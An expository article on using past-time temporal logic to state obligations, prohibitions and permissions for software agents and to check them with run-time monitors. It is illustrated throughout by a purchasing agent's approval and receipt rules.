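# Past-Time Temporal Logic for Stating Norms and Checking Compliance in Multi-Agent Systems

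## Norms for software agents and why the past matters

A multi-agent system is a group of autonomous programs that act in a shared environment, such as trading programs in an electronic market or robots in a warehouse. A norm is a rule about what these agents should do, should not do or may do, and an agent can break it unless something prevents the breach. Many norms refer to the past. For example, a purchasing program may be allowed to pay an invoice only if a manager has approved the purchase and has not since withdrawn the approval. Past-time temporal logic is a formal language for stating such rules. The truth of its formulas depends only on events up to now, so a separate program, called a monitor, can check them as events arrive.

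A team that writes every program in a system can, in principle, do without norms, because it can build the behaviour it wants into the code. Nobody can do that in an open system. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, call a system open when outsiders do not know how its members work inside, the members do not necessarily share a goal, and nobody can predict their interactions in advance. (Other writers call a system open when agents can join and leave it at will.) Artikis and Sergot use the example of a version of NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods over the internet. A consumer program asks for a quote, the merchant program gives one, and the consumer accepts it. The merchant then sends the goods to an intermediary, and the consumer sends it a payment order. If all is well, the intermediary transfers the money and delivers the goods. But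 the parties behind these programs have competing interests. A merchant may exaggerate what it is selling, or a payment order may fail to clear, and an observer who cannot see the code can only guess whether the failure was a bug or deliberate.

Artikis and Sergot therefore state their rules entirely in terms of behaviour that an outsider can observe. Cranefield (2005) reaches a similar position by considering enforcement in *A rule language for modelling and monitoring social expectations in multi-agent systems*. Verifying agents' code to make sure they conform is impossible in an open system, so their conduct has to be checked while the system runs.

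### The basic terms

An obligation requires something of an agent, such as having insurance for a car. A prohibition forbids something, such as returning a library book late. A permission leaves an agent free to do something. For example, a NetBill merchant may quote any price. An agent can violate an obligation or a prohibition, but not a permission. A violation is a point in the history at which an agent has broken a norm, such as the moment the library book becomes overdue. A sanction is a response to a violation, like the library's fine.

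Regimentation makes it impossible to violate a norm. The standard example, from Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, is a railway platform with a gate that opens only to a valid ticket. On a line without gates, passengers can board without a ticket and risk an inspection and a penalty. The same volume notes that the gate is an imperfect example, since a determined passenger can break through it. It also notes that a designer can often block a forbidden action, but forcing an autonomous agent to perform a required one is harder, so most obligations rest on incentives and deterrents.

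Regimentation takes away much of the agents' autonomy. Sanctions preserve it, but they work only where the system can observe the breach. The police, for example, can fine a speeding driver only if someone or something measured the speed. Alechina, Dastani and Logan discuss this trade-off in a survey for a journal issue that is also titled *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, which Villata (2018) edited. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) accordingly treats monitoring as the foundation of accountability, enforcement and sanctioning.

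An agent can lack permission to do something and still do it with full effect. Artikis and Sergot borrow an example from the philosopher David Makinson, in which a priest marries a couple against his church's orders. The couple are still married, but the priest faces a reprimand. Artikis and Sergot call the ability to bring about such a result institutional power, and distinguish it from both permission and the physical capability to act. Similarly, a program that pays an invoice without approval has still spent the money and may well have settled the invoice.

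### States, runs and histories

Defining exactly when an agent has broken a norm requires a model of how the system changes over time. Alechina, Dastani and Logan use a graph, $M = (S, R, V)$. $S$ is a finite, non-empty set of states, each a configuration of the system at one moment. $R \subseteq S \times S$ is the set of possible transitions from one state to the next, and every state has at least one outgoing transition. $V$ assigns to each state the set of atoms, or basic statements, that are true there.

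A run $\rho$ is an infinite sequence of states that begins in the initial state and follows the transitions. The state at position $i$ is $\rho[i]$. A history is the finite part of a run that has happened so far, and a recorded history is also called a trace. Many runs can share one history, because the same past can continue in different ways, and a monitor can use only the history.

Consider a purchasing agent that works under two rules:

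- N1: do not pay unless a manager has approved the purchase and has not revoked the approval since.
- N2: after paying, file a receipt before the books close.

N1 is a prohibition with an exception, and N2 is an obligation with a deadline. Five atoms are enough to describe the events: *approve*, *revoke*, *pay*, *receipt* and *close*. Each state contains only the atoms for the events of that step. Here is a history of eight steps.

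| Step | Events | Approval in force? | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | yes | no payment | nothing due |
| 2 | pay | yes | kept | receipt due |
| 3 | revoke | no | no payment | receipt due |
| 4 | pay | no | **broken** | receipt due |
| 5 | receipt | no | no payment | receipt filed |
| 6 | close | no | no payment | kept |
| 7 | approve, pay | yes | kept | receipt due |
| 8 | close | yes | no payment | **broken** |

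The agent breaks N1 at step 4, because the manager revoked the approval one step earlier. It breaks N2 at step 8, when the books close and it has not filed a receipt for a payment. At step 7 it has not yet broken N2, because it could still file the receipt before the books close.

Even rules this short need some interpretation. In the table, an approval covers any number of payments until someone revokes it, an approval in the same step as a payment counts, and the single receipt at step 5 covers both the payment at step 2 and the one at step 4. A finance department might well want one approval and one receipt per payment. The rules would then have to identify individual payments, much as Artikis and Sergot say a fuller version of their NetBill specification would need a transaction number on every action.

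### Why the current state is not enough

Compare steps 2 and 4. In both, the agent pays and nothing else happens, so the two states carry exactly the same atoms:

$$V(\rho[2]) = V(\rho[4]) = \{\textit{pay}\}$$

Any test that takes only these atoms as input must give the same result at steps 2 and 4. But the payment at step 2 complies with N1 and the payment at step 4 violates it, so no test of the current state can classify both payments correctly. The difference is due to step 3, which is already in the past when the agent pays again.

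A designer could instead add an atom *approved* to the state, switch it on at each approval and off at each revocation, and forbid payment whenever it is off. N1 needs only this one bit of memory, and another bit, for "receipt due", would handle N2. A monitor therefore need not keep the whole record, and practical monitoring depends on that. But the added atom is a summary of the history. Someone has to decide which events change it and make sure that every part of the system updates it correctly, and those instructions are a rule about the past in another form. Designers also can't always add atoms, since the system may belong to somebody else.

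Alechina, Dastani and Logan make the same observation about a broader class of norms, those with a triggering condition and a deadline. N2 belongs to this class, with payment as the trigger and closing as the deadline. They note that a state of the transition system alone does not determine whether an agent violates such a norm there, because several paths may lead to that state and the norm may have been triggered on only some of them. They therefore evaluate these norms on runs. Whether a violation occurs at $\rho[i]$ depends only on the part of the run that ends at $\rho[i]$.

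### From social laws to monitors

Early work on rules for artificial agents assumed that the agents would never break them, so it had little use for a record of violations. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) were thinking of a plan at Stanford to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer could not foresee every encounter between robots, and robots that negotiated each one would do little else. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that the designers fix a social law in advance, such as "keep to the right of the path".

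They proved that laws of this sort can work. Under the simplest one, every robot on an $n \times n$ grid keeps moving along one fixed, snaking circuit. No two robots ever collide, and each reaches any goal within a number of steps proportional to $n^2$. However, a robot may have to travel a long way to reach a nearby goal. A second, more elaborate law lets robots that can detect their neighbours take far more direct routes. Both guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the law. Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that this assumption is weak, because where each agent has a different designer, some of them may find it irrational to follow the law.

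Electronic institutions avoided the problem by regimentation, which makes violations impossible. An electronic institution is a software environment that assigns roles to agents and specifies which steps each role may take in an interaction. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) reports that agents can never violate the norms in ISLANDER, an early tool for specifying such institutions. AMELI, the software that runs ISLANDER's institutions, regiments the messages that agents exchange. This suits an auction house, where nearly everything that matters is a message, but it is less useful for conduct that the institution does not control.

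Around 2005 researchers began to design languages for monitoring agents that could break rules and were expected to do so. Cranefield presented his at a workshop in Utrecht in July 2005, remarking that run-time checking had received little attention. His language combines past and future operators with explicit time intervals. In his main example, a company sells weekly market reports. If a customer pays within a week of receiving the quote, the company must send a report every week for 52 weeks or until the customer cancels. The monitor checks the condition of each rule against the current state and the history. When the condition is met, the monitor adds the rule's requirement to a list of expectations, and after each new event it marks every expectation as fulfilled, violated or still open. The company's promise also uses a past operator to state that if the company has sent no report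 since the start of the week, it must send one before the week ends.

Researchers on these questions came from logic, law, the social sciences and computer science, and they disagreed about what a norm was. Three seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, were meant to bring some order to the field. The first, in 2007, focused on finding common definitions; the second, in 2009, covered norms as a means of regulating human and artificial systems; the third, in 2012, brought together some forty specialists and led to a 2013 volume edited by Andrighetto and colleagues. Its opening chapter offers three definitions of a normative multi-agent system instead of a single definition of "norm". One starts from patterns of behaviour in a society. Another requires that agents be able to decide whether to follow the norms, and that the system specify how far agents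 can change them. The third lists the mechanisms that such a system needs, including ones to detect violations. The special issue of 2018 collected four surveys written for a handbook of the field.

Temporal logic was one notation among several throughout this period. Alechina and colleagues describe tools based on defeasible logic (in which exceptions can override rules), dynamic logic (which describes the effects of actions), and answer set programming (a form of logic programming). They conclude that no formalism suits every purpose, and their examples support this. In one language based on dynamic logic, the rule that a borrower must eventually return a book is easy to express, but the same rule for several books is awkward. A language built on linear temporal logic (LTL) can use verification software that engineers have been improving for decades, but it has no built-in operators for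 obligation and permission.

Artikis and Sergot chose the event calculus mainly because their implementation of it ran more efficiently than the alternatives when they needed answers during execution. In the event calculus, a fact holds at a given time if an earlier event initiated it and no event has terminated it since, which is very close to the idea behind N1. In their version, a fact starts to hold only after the event that initiates it, and it still holds at the moment of the event that terminates it. Writing N1 this way would make the payment at step 7 a violation, because the approval would take effect only after that step. The same payment complies if N1 uses the temporal operator "since" as Alechina, Dastani and Logan define it, because their definition includes the present moment.

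## Past-time temporal logic and how it is evaluated

Past-time temporal logic extends ordinary propositional logic with operators that look backwards along a history. Its smallest formulas are atoms, such as *pay* or *revoke*. Larger formulas combine smaller ones with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with four temporal operators:

- $\mathsf{Y}\varphi$ ("yesterday") is true now if $\varphi$ was true one step ago.
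- $\mathsf{P}\varphi$ ("once") is true now if $\varphi$ is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- $\mathsf{H}\varphi$ ("always so far") is true now if $\varphi$ is true now and was true at every earlier step.
- $\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \psi$ ("since") is true now if $\psi$ held at some point and $\varphi$ has held at every step after it, up to now.

N1, the purchasing agent's rule about approvals, needs only "since":

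$$\textit{pay} \rightarrow (\neg \textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve})$$

If the agent pays now, a manager must have approved at this step or an earlier one, with no revocation since. At a step without a payment, the formula is true because an "if … then" formula is true whenever its condition is false.

### Exact definitions

"Yesterday" and "since" are enough to define the other two operators. Write $\rho, i \models \varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is true at step $i$ of the run $\rho$", and count steps from 1. Then:

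- $\rho, i \models p$, for an atom $p$, if and only if $p \in V(\rho[i])$.
- $\rho, i \models \neg\varphi$ if and only if $\varphi$ is not true at step $i$.
- $\rho, i \models \varphi \wedge \psi$ if and only if both $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are true at step $i$.
- $\rho, i \models \mathsf{Y}\varphi$ if and only if $i > 1$ and $\rho, i-1 \models \varphi$.
- $\rho, i \models \varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \psi$ if and only if there is a step $k$ with $1 \le k \le i$ such that $\rho, k \models \psi$, and $\rho, j \models \varphi$ for every $j$ with $k < j \le i$.

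$\mathsf{P}\varphi$ is short for $\top \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \varphi$, where $\top$ is a formula that is always true, and $\mathsf{H}\varphi$ is short for $\neg\mathsf{P}\neg\varphi$. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues) uses the same definitions but numbers the steps differently. No clause refers to a step after $i$, so the truth of every formula at $i$ depends only on the history up to $i$.

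The definition of "since" requires $\varphi$ only at steps strictly after $k$. If a manager approves and revokes in the same step, N1 therefore treats the approval as valid. A finance department would probably want the opposite, and could replace *approve* in the formula with $\textit{approve} \wedge \neg\textit{revoke}$. Havelund and Roşu's *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* defines an interval operator that also treats such an approval as invalid. The formula $[\textit{approve}, \textit{revoke})$ is true if there was an approval and no revocation has occurred in that step or since.

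The first step has no predecessor, so $\mathsf{Y}\varphi$ is false there for every $\varphi$. In particular, $\mathsf{Y}\top$ is false at the first step and true at all others, so $\neg\mathsf{Y}\top$ marks the start of a history. The formulas $\neg\mathsf{Y}\varphi$ and $\mathsf{Y}\neg\varphi$ are not equivalent, since only $\neg\mathsf{Y}\varphi$ is true at the first step.

Havelund and Roşu instead give $\mathsf{Y}\varphi$ the same truth value as $\varphi$ at the first step. A monitor may start long after the program it watches, and they think the best guess about the unseen past is that nothing was changing. They find the usual convention awkward for related atoms because it makes both "the gate was up" and "the gate was down" false at the first step, even though a gate is either up or down.

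The choice of convention can change a verdict. For example, the stricter rule $\textit{pay} \rightarrow \mathsf{Y}\,\textit{approve}$ requires an approval exactly one step before each payment. Suppose a monitor starts at step 7 of the example history, where the manager approves and the agent pays. The payment breaks the rule under the usual convention but complies under Havelund and Roşu's, which treats the approval as having also held one step earlier.

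*Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) defines "yesterday" in the usual way but marks the start of a run with $\mathsf{Y}\bot$, where $\bot$ is a formula that is never true. Under that definition, $\mathsf{Y}\bot$ is false at every step, including the first, so it cannot mark the start. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues), a later paper with some of the same authors, adds a clause that makes $\mathsf{Y}\varphi$ true at the first step when $\varphi$ is a contradiction. With this clause, $\mathsf{Y}\bot$ does mark the start, but $\neg\mathsf{Y}\top$ already does so under the usual definition.

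### The future operators

Standard LTL looks ahead instead, and each of its operators has a counterpart in the past.

| Past operator | Future operator | The future operator is true at step $i$ if |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{Y}\varphi$ | $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ ("next") | $\varphi$ is true at step $i+1$ |
| $\mathsf{P}\varphi$ | $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually") | $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ or some later step |
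| $\mathsf{H}\varphi$ | $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ ("always") | $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ and every later step |
| $\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \psi$ | $\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \psi$ ("until") | $\psi$ is true at some step $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ is true from step $i$ up to the step before $j$ |

Swapping past operators for their future counterparts reverses the direction of time. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a past-time formula is true at the end of a finite trace exactly when the swapped formula is true at the start of the same trace read backwards. On the trace read forwards, the two formulas usually have different truth values. Swapping the operator in N1 gives $\textit{pay} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \textit{approve})$, which lets the agent pay on the basis of a future approval. In the example history, this formula is false at step 2, where N1 is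 true, because the revocation at step 3 precedes the next approval. It is true at step 4, where N1 is false, because the manager approves again at step 7 and nobody revokes in between.

The past is also finite and fixed, so $\mathsf{P}\,\textit{approve}$ has a definite value at every step. The future is open. At step 2 of the example, a monitor can't determine whether $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{receipt}$ is true, and it will never be able to if no receipt comes.

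### The update rule

A program that applied the definition of "since" literally would search back through the whole history at every step. A program can avoid this search by using the formula's value from the previous step.

Suppose that $\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \psi$ is true at step $i$. Then $\psi$ was true at some step $k \le i$, and $\varphi$ was true at every step after $k$ up to $i$. If $k = i$, then $\psi$ is true now, and there are no later steps at which to check $\varphi$. If $k < i$, then $\varphi$ is true now. The same $k$ also satisfies the definition at step $i-1$, so $\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \psi$ was true one step ago. The argument works in reverse too: if $\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \psi$ was true one step ago and $\varphi$ is true now, the same $k$ still serves. Therefore:

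$$\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \psi \;\equiv\; \psi \vee \big(\varphi \wedge \mathsf{Y}(\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \psi)\big)$$

At the first step the part with $\mathsf{Y}$ is false, so $\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \psi$ has the value of $\psi$. The other operators have similar rules. $\mathsf{P}\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true now or $\mathsf{P}\varphi$ was true one step ago. $\mathsf{H}\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true now and, except at the first step, $\mathsf{H}\varphi$ was true one step ago.

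"Until" has a matching rule, $\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \psi \equiv \psi \vee (\varphi \wedge \mathsf{X}(\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \psi))$, but it is much less useful to a monitor because it depends on a value at the next step, which has not happened yet.

A monitor can therefore evaluate a past-time formula by working from its smallest parts up to the whole. At each step it reads the atoms, computes the connectives from the current values of their parts, and computes the temporal operators from current values and those of the previous step. Between steps it needs to store only one bit, true or false, for each subformula, however long the history gets. Varricchione and colleagues state the general proposition that if the same atoms hold now in two histories, and every subformula had the same value in both one step ago, then the formula now has the same value in both.

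N1 has six subformulas: *pay*, *revoke*, *approve*, $\neg\textit{revoke}$, the "since" formula, and N1 itself. Here is its evaluation over the eight steps of the example.

| Step | Events | "Since" formula one step ago | $\neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve}$ now | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | (none) | true: approval now | true |
| 2 | pay | true | true: still in force | true |
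| 3 | revoke | true | false: revocation now | true |
| 4 | pay | false | false | **false** |
| 5 | receipt | false | false | true |
| 6 | close | false | false | true |
| 7 | approve, pay | false | true: approval now | true |
| 8 | close | true | true: still in force | true |

N1 is false only at step 4. It is true again at step 5 because it concerns only a payment made at the current step. A designer who wants a lasting record of the violation can use $\mathsf{H}(\textit{pay} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve}))$, which becomes false at step 4 and stays false for the rest of the history.

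For N1, one of these six bits is enough, because the monitor uses only the value of the "since" formula at the next step. The whole program comes to two lines, run at each step, with *ok* set to false at the start:

```
ok := approve or (ok and not revoke)
if pay and not ok then report a violation
```

### Generating monitors automatically

Havelund and Roşu automated this construction in 2002, as part of a NASA project to test software by checking its executions. Their algorithm takes any past-time formula and generates a program specialised for it. The program stores two bits for each subformula, one for the current step and one for the previous step. After each event, it computes the current bits, starting with the smallest subformulas, and reports a violation if the bit for the whole formula is false. It then copies the current bits over the previous ones.

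For N1 this takes twelve bits. The running time is proportional to the number of events times the size of the formula. Havelund and Roşu then noticed that, as in the two-line program, only the values used at the next step need to be stored, one for each temporal operator. Their worked example has nine subformulas and needs only three stored bits.

In *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, Roşu later gave a direct way to generate monitors that use one bit per temporal operator, and showed that in general no monitor can use substantially fewer. Suppose a company has ten kinds of purchase, each with its own approvals, revocations and payments, and its own copy of N1. Any combination of the ten approvals may be in force, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities. The next event could be a payment of any kind, so the monitor must distinguish all of them, which takes ten bits.

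These monitors use few computing resources partly because they check only one execution at a time. They therefore cannot prove that a program will always comply. Havelund and Roşu accepted this limit because methods that examine every possible execution did not scale well to real programs.

### What past operators add to LTL

Past operators do not let LTL express anything new about whole runs. Every formula that mixes past and future operators has a counterpart with only future operators that is true at the first state of exactly the same infinite runs. Markey (2022) credits this result to Kamp (1968) and to Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi (1980) in the talk slides *Temporal logic with forgettable past*.

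N1 illustrates the translation. As a standing rule it is $\mathsf{G}(\textit{pay} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve}))$. To write it without "since", let $\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{W}} \psi$ ("weak until") mean that $\varphi$ stays true until $\psi$ becomes true, or forever if $\psi$ never does. An equivalent rule is:

$$(\neg\textit{pay} \mathbin{\mathsf{W}} \textit{approve}) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\big((\textit{revoke} \wedge \neg\textit{approve}) \rightarrow (\neg\textit{pay} \mathbin{\mathsf{W}} \textit{approve})\big)$$

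With future-time operators, the norm needs separate conditions for the start of the run and for the time after a revocation. No payment may occur before the first approval, and after each revocation no payment may occur until a new approval. The past-time operator "since" covers both cases.

The equivalence holds only from the first state. At step 4, a formula with only future operators has the same value whatever happened at steps 1 to 3, so it cannot show whether the payment had approval. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002), in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, therefore distinguish initial equivalence, which compares formulas at the first state, from global equivalence, which compares them at every state. Initial equivalence is enough for two specifications of a whole system, because both apply from the start, but not for a component that has to decide immediately whether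 a payment complies.

Translations also go wrong easily. In Markey's example, a conference must not accept a paper that nobody has submitted. The formula $\mathsf{G}\neg\textit{submit} \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\neg\textit{accepted}$ is too weak, because it allows acceptance before submission. His version with past operators is $\neg\mathsf{F}(\textit{accepted} \wedge \mathsf{Y}\mathsf{H}\neg\textit{submit})$, and he gives $\neg(\neg\textit{submit} \mathbin{\mathsf{U}} \textit{accepted})$ as its equivalent at the first state. With the usual definition of "yesterday", however, the past version allows the conference to accept a paper at the first step, because $\mathsf{Y}\mathsf{H}\neg\textit{submit}$ is false there, while the future version forbids it. Replacing $\mathsf{Y}\mathsf{H}\neg\textit{submit}$ with $\neg\mathsf{Y}\mathsf{P}\,\textit{submit}$ removes this difference.

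The main argument for past operators is that they make rules easier to write. De Giacomo and colleagues trace it to a 1985 paper by Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck, *The Glory of the Past*. One of their own examples is the rule that a passenger must buy a new ticket before each bus ride, and the same pattern gives a version of N1 with one approval per payment:

$$\textit{pay} \rightarrow \mathsf{Y}\big((\neg\textit{pay} \wedge \neg\textit{revoke}) \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve}\big)$$

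Under this rule, the payment at step 2 uses up the approval from step 1. The payment at step 7 becomes a violation, because "yesterday" excludes an approval given in the same step.

### Shorter formulas and smaller automata

Past operators can also make formulas exponentially shorter. Researchers had long suspected this, and Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen gave what they believed was the first direct proof. They considered the property that $p_0$ must have its original value at every step where $p_1, \dots, p_n$ all have the values they had at the first step. For example, a rule might require the same decision as on the first day whenever all $n$ conditions are as they were that day. With past operators, the formula grows only in proportion to $n$, because $\mathsf{P}(\neg\mathsf{Y}\top \wedge p_1)$ gives the first value of $p_1$ directly, and the other atoms can be handled the same way.

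Suppose a future formula $\varphi_n$ expresses the same property. Since it ignores everything before the step at which it is evaluated, $\mathsf{G}\varphi_n$ requires every step, not just the first, to be consistent with all later steps in this way. Any two steps that agree on $p_1, \dots, p_n$ must then agree on $p_0$. An automaton that checks this has to remember which of the $2^n$ combinations it has already seen. Laroussinie and colleagues use an earlier result that any formula for this property has length at least on the order of $2^n$, which is over a million for twenty conditions. Adding $\mathsf{G}$ lengthens a formula by only one symbol, so $\varphi_n$ must be that long as well. Markey returned to the subject the following year in *Temporal Logic with Past is Exponentially More Succinct*.

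This brevity does not make verification harder in the worst case. Checking whether all runs of a finite system satisfy a formula is PSPACE-complete with or without past operators, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Laroussinie and colleagues found that adding the operator "from now on" makes verification EXPSPACE-complete, so some cases need exponentially more memory. This operator discards everything before the current step, so that after someone resets an alarm, for example, only a new problem can justify its ringing. For this particular rule, "since" is enough, as in $\textit{alarm} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{reset} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{problem})$.

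A monitor works on finite histories. For this setting, De Giacomo and colleagues compare pure-past LTL, which has only past operators and is evaluated at the last step, with LTL on finite traces, which has only future operators and is evaluated at the first. The two can express the same properties, but they differ in the size of the deterministic automaton that recognises a property. Such an automaton has a fixed set of states and exactly one move from each state for each possible input. The number of states is at most exponential in the length of a past-time formula, but can be doubly exponential in the length of a future formula. The past-time bound is smaller because a monitor that stores $k$ bits has at most $2^k$ configurations, each of which can serve as one state of the automaton.

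Only someone who writes the rule in the past tense from the start gets this advantage. De Giacomo and colleagues found that the best known translation from future to past can make a formula triply exponentially longer, which cancels the advantage. Artale, Geatti and colleagues proved in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* that on finite traces each notation can be exponentially more succinct than the other, depending on the property. N1 is short in the past tense because it is about what has already happened.

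### What the logic cannot express

A past-time formula can count up to a fixed number. For example, $\mathsf{P}(\textit{pay} \wedge \mathsf{Y}\mathsf{P}\,\textit{pay})$ is true once the agent has paid at two or more steps. But no formula can count modulo a number, so none can express "the agent has made an even number of payments", or the rule that every second payment needs a second signature.

The update rule shows why no past-time formula can express "an even number of payments". Suppose the agent pays at every step and nothing else happens, so the values of the atoms never change. If the parts of a formula have settled on fixed values, combining them with "not" or "and" gives a fixed value, and $\mathsf{Y}\varphi$ settles one step after $\varphi$. Once $\varphi$ and $\psi$ have settled, $\varphi \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \psi$ stays true if $\psi$ is true and stays false if both are false.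 If only $\varphi$ is true, it keeps its previous value. Every past-time formula therefore eventually stops changing on this history, but the truth value of "an even number of payments" changes at every step.

This limit comes from the notation rather than from memory, since a program can track whether the number of payments is odd or even by flipping a single bit. A designer can add that bit to the state as an atom, or use a richer language. De Giacomo and colleagues also describe a past-time version of linear dynamic logic, which combines temporal formulas with regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in sequences. It can express every property that a finite automaton can recognise, including counting modulo a number, and the size of its automata is still at most exponential in the length of the formula.

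Other extensions need more memory. Roşu studied regular expressions with an added operator for "any sequence that does not match this pattern". These describe the same class of properties as ordinary regular expressions, but for some of them, the monitor's memory grows with the expression's length $n$ faster than $2^n$, $2^{2^n}$ or any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

None of these languages can express certain ordinary business rules. "Never make more payments than there have been approvals" requires a counter with no upper limit, but a finite automaton has only a fixed number of states. A rule requiring one receipt per payment needs invoice numbers, which an atom such as *pay* cannot carry. A designer can introduce a separate atom for each invoice only if the list of invoices is known and finite. The operators also measure time in steps, so they cannot directly express "within seven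 days" unless every step lasts a known length of time. Cranefield's language can express such a rule directly because it has explicit time intervals.

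## Writing obligations, prohibitions and permissions as formulas

A designer states a norm in past-time temporal logic by writing a formula that is true at exactly the steps where an agent breaks the norm, because the logic has no operators for "ought" or "may". For N1, this violation formula is $\textit{pay} \wedge \neg(\neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve})$, the negation of the rule given earlier. The table below gives a pattern for each common kind of norm. Its single letters can stand for any past-time formula.

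| Norm | Violation formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do not do $a$ while $c$ holds | $a \wedge c$ | No payment after a revocation until a new approval: $\textit{pay} \wedge (\neg\textit{approve} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{revoke})$ |
| Do not do $a$ unless $e$ permits it | $a \wedge \neg e$ | N1: $\textit{pay} \wedge \neg(\neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve})$ |
| Keep $m$ true while $c$ holds | $\neg m \wedge c$ | Keep the audit log on while an approval is in force: $\neg\textit{log} \wedge (\neg\textit{revoke} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{approve})$ |
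| After $c$, do $b$ before the deadline $d$ | $d \wedge (\neg b \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} c)$ | N2: $\textit{close} \wedge (\neg\textit{receipt} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{pay})$ |

The conditional prohibition in the first row takes effect only after a revocation, so it doesn't cover payments made before any manager has approved anything. N1 covers these payments because it forbids every payment and then makes an exception.

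A permission has no violation formula of its own, since nobody can violate it. It appears only as an exception inside a prohibition. If the company also lets the agent pay without approval in an emergency, the designer has to add $\neg\textit{emergency}$ to the violation formula for N1. Some writers on norms dispute that permissions are only exceptions to prohibitions.

The obligation to keep the audit log on has the same form as a prohibition, because it forbids any state in which the log is off. It applies from the step of the approval onward. Putting $\mathsf{Y}$ in front of the "since" formula gives the agent one step to switch the log on, but the duty then also covers the step of the revocation.

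Past operators are enough to express the violation of an obligation with a deadline, because we can check for it at the deadline. When the agent pays, nobody can yet know whether it will file the receipt, but we can check the violation formula for N2 when the books close, using only what has already happened. Here is the formula over the eight steps of the example.

| Step | Events | $\neg\textit{receipt} \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{pay}$ | N2 violated? |
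|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | false | no |
| 2 | pay | true: payment now | no |
| 3 | revoke | true: still no receipt | no |
| 4 | pay | true: payment now | no |
| 5 | receipt | false: receipt now | no |
| 6 | close | false | no |
| 7 | approve, pay | true: payment now | no |
| 8 | close | true: still no receipt | **yes** |

The formula gives the right verdict at step 8, but it can report the same missing receipt many times and cannot distinguish one payment from another.

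### Reporting a missing receipt only once

Suppose nothing happens at step 9 and the books close again at step 10. The agent still has not filed the receipt for the payment at step 7, so the violation formula is true again at step 10 and at every later close until the agent files it. An auditor who counted these reports would overstate the number of missing receipts.

To avoid this, the formula can look for a payment with neither a receipt nor a close after it:

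$$\textit{close} \wedge \neg\textit{receipt} \wedge \mathsf{Y}\big((\neg\textit{receipt} \wedge \neg\textit{close}) \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} \textit{pay}\big)$$

At step 8, the part after $\mathsf{Y}$ refers to step 7, where the agent paid, so the whole formula is true. At step 10, it refers to step 9. The books closed between the payment and step 9, so the formula is false and the monitor does not repeat its report. Without the "yesterday" operator, the close at the current step would make the "since" part false. If the agent pays in the same step as a close, the monitor reports the payment immediately under the first version, but under the new one the agent has until the next close.

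*Reasoning about Normative Update* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2013) builds a similar cut-off into the definition of a norm. Its conditional norms have a trigger, a condition that the agent must bring about or avoid, a deadline and a sanction. In N2 the trigger is *pay*, the required condition is *receipt* and the deadline is *close*. Once triggered, a norm stays in effect until the agent obeys or violates it, even if the trigger stops being true. It then lapses in the next state, unless the trigger is true in that state.

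Their violation formula for an obligation with trigger $c$, required condition $\varphi$ and deadline $d$ is:

$$d \wedge \neg\varphi \wedge \Big(\big((\neg\varphi \wedge \neg d) \mathbin{\mathsf{S}} (c \wedge \neg\varphi \wedge \neg d)\big) \vee c\Big)$$

This formula contains a slip. The "since" part can be true now only if at least one of its two sides is true now, and both sides include $\neg d$. But the formula also requires $d$ to be true now, so the "since" part always fails. The formula therefore detects a violation only if the trigger and the deadline fall in the same state, and it would miss the violation at step 8 of the example. Putting $\mathsf{Y}$ in front of the "since" part corrects this and matches Alechina and colleagues' verbal explanation.

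Letting a norm lapse after a violation works well for a missing receipt but less well for a prohibition. Suppose a designer writes part of N1 as a conditional norm, with *revoke* as the trigger, *pay* as the forbidden condition and *approve* as the deadline. The payment at step 4 violates it. If the agent paid again at step 5, still without approval, that payment would not be a second violation, because the norm would have lapsed until the next revocation. Under the "since" version of N1, every unauthorised payment counts as a violation.

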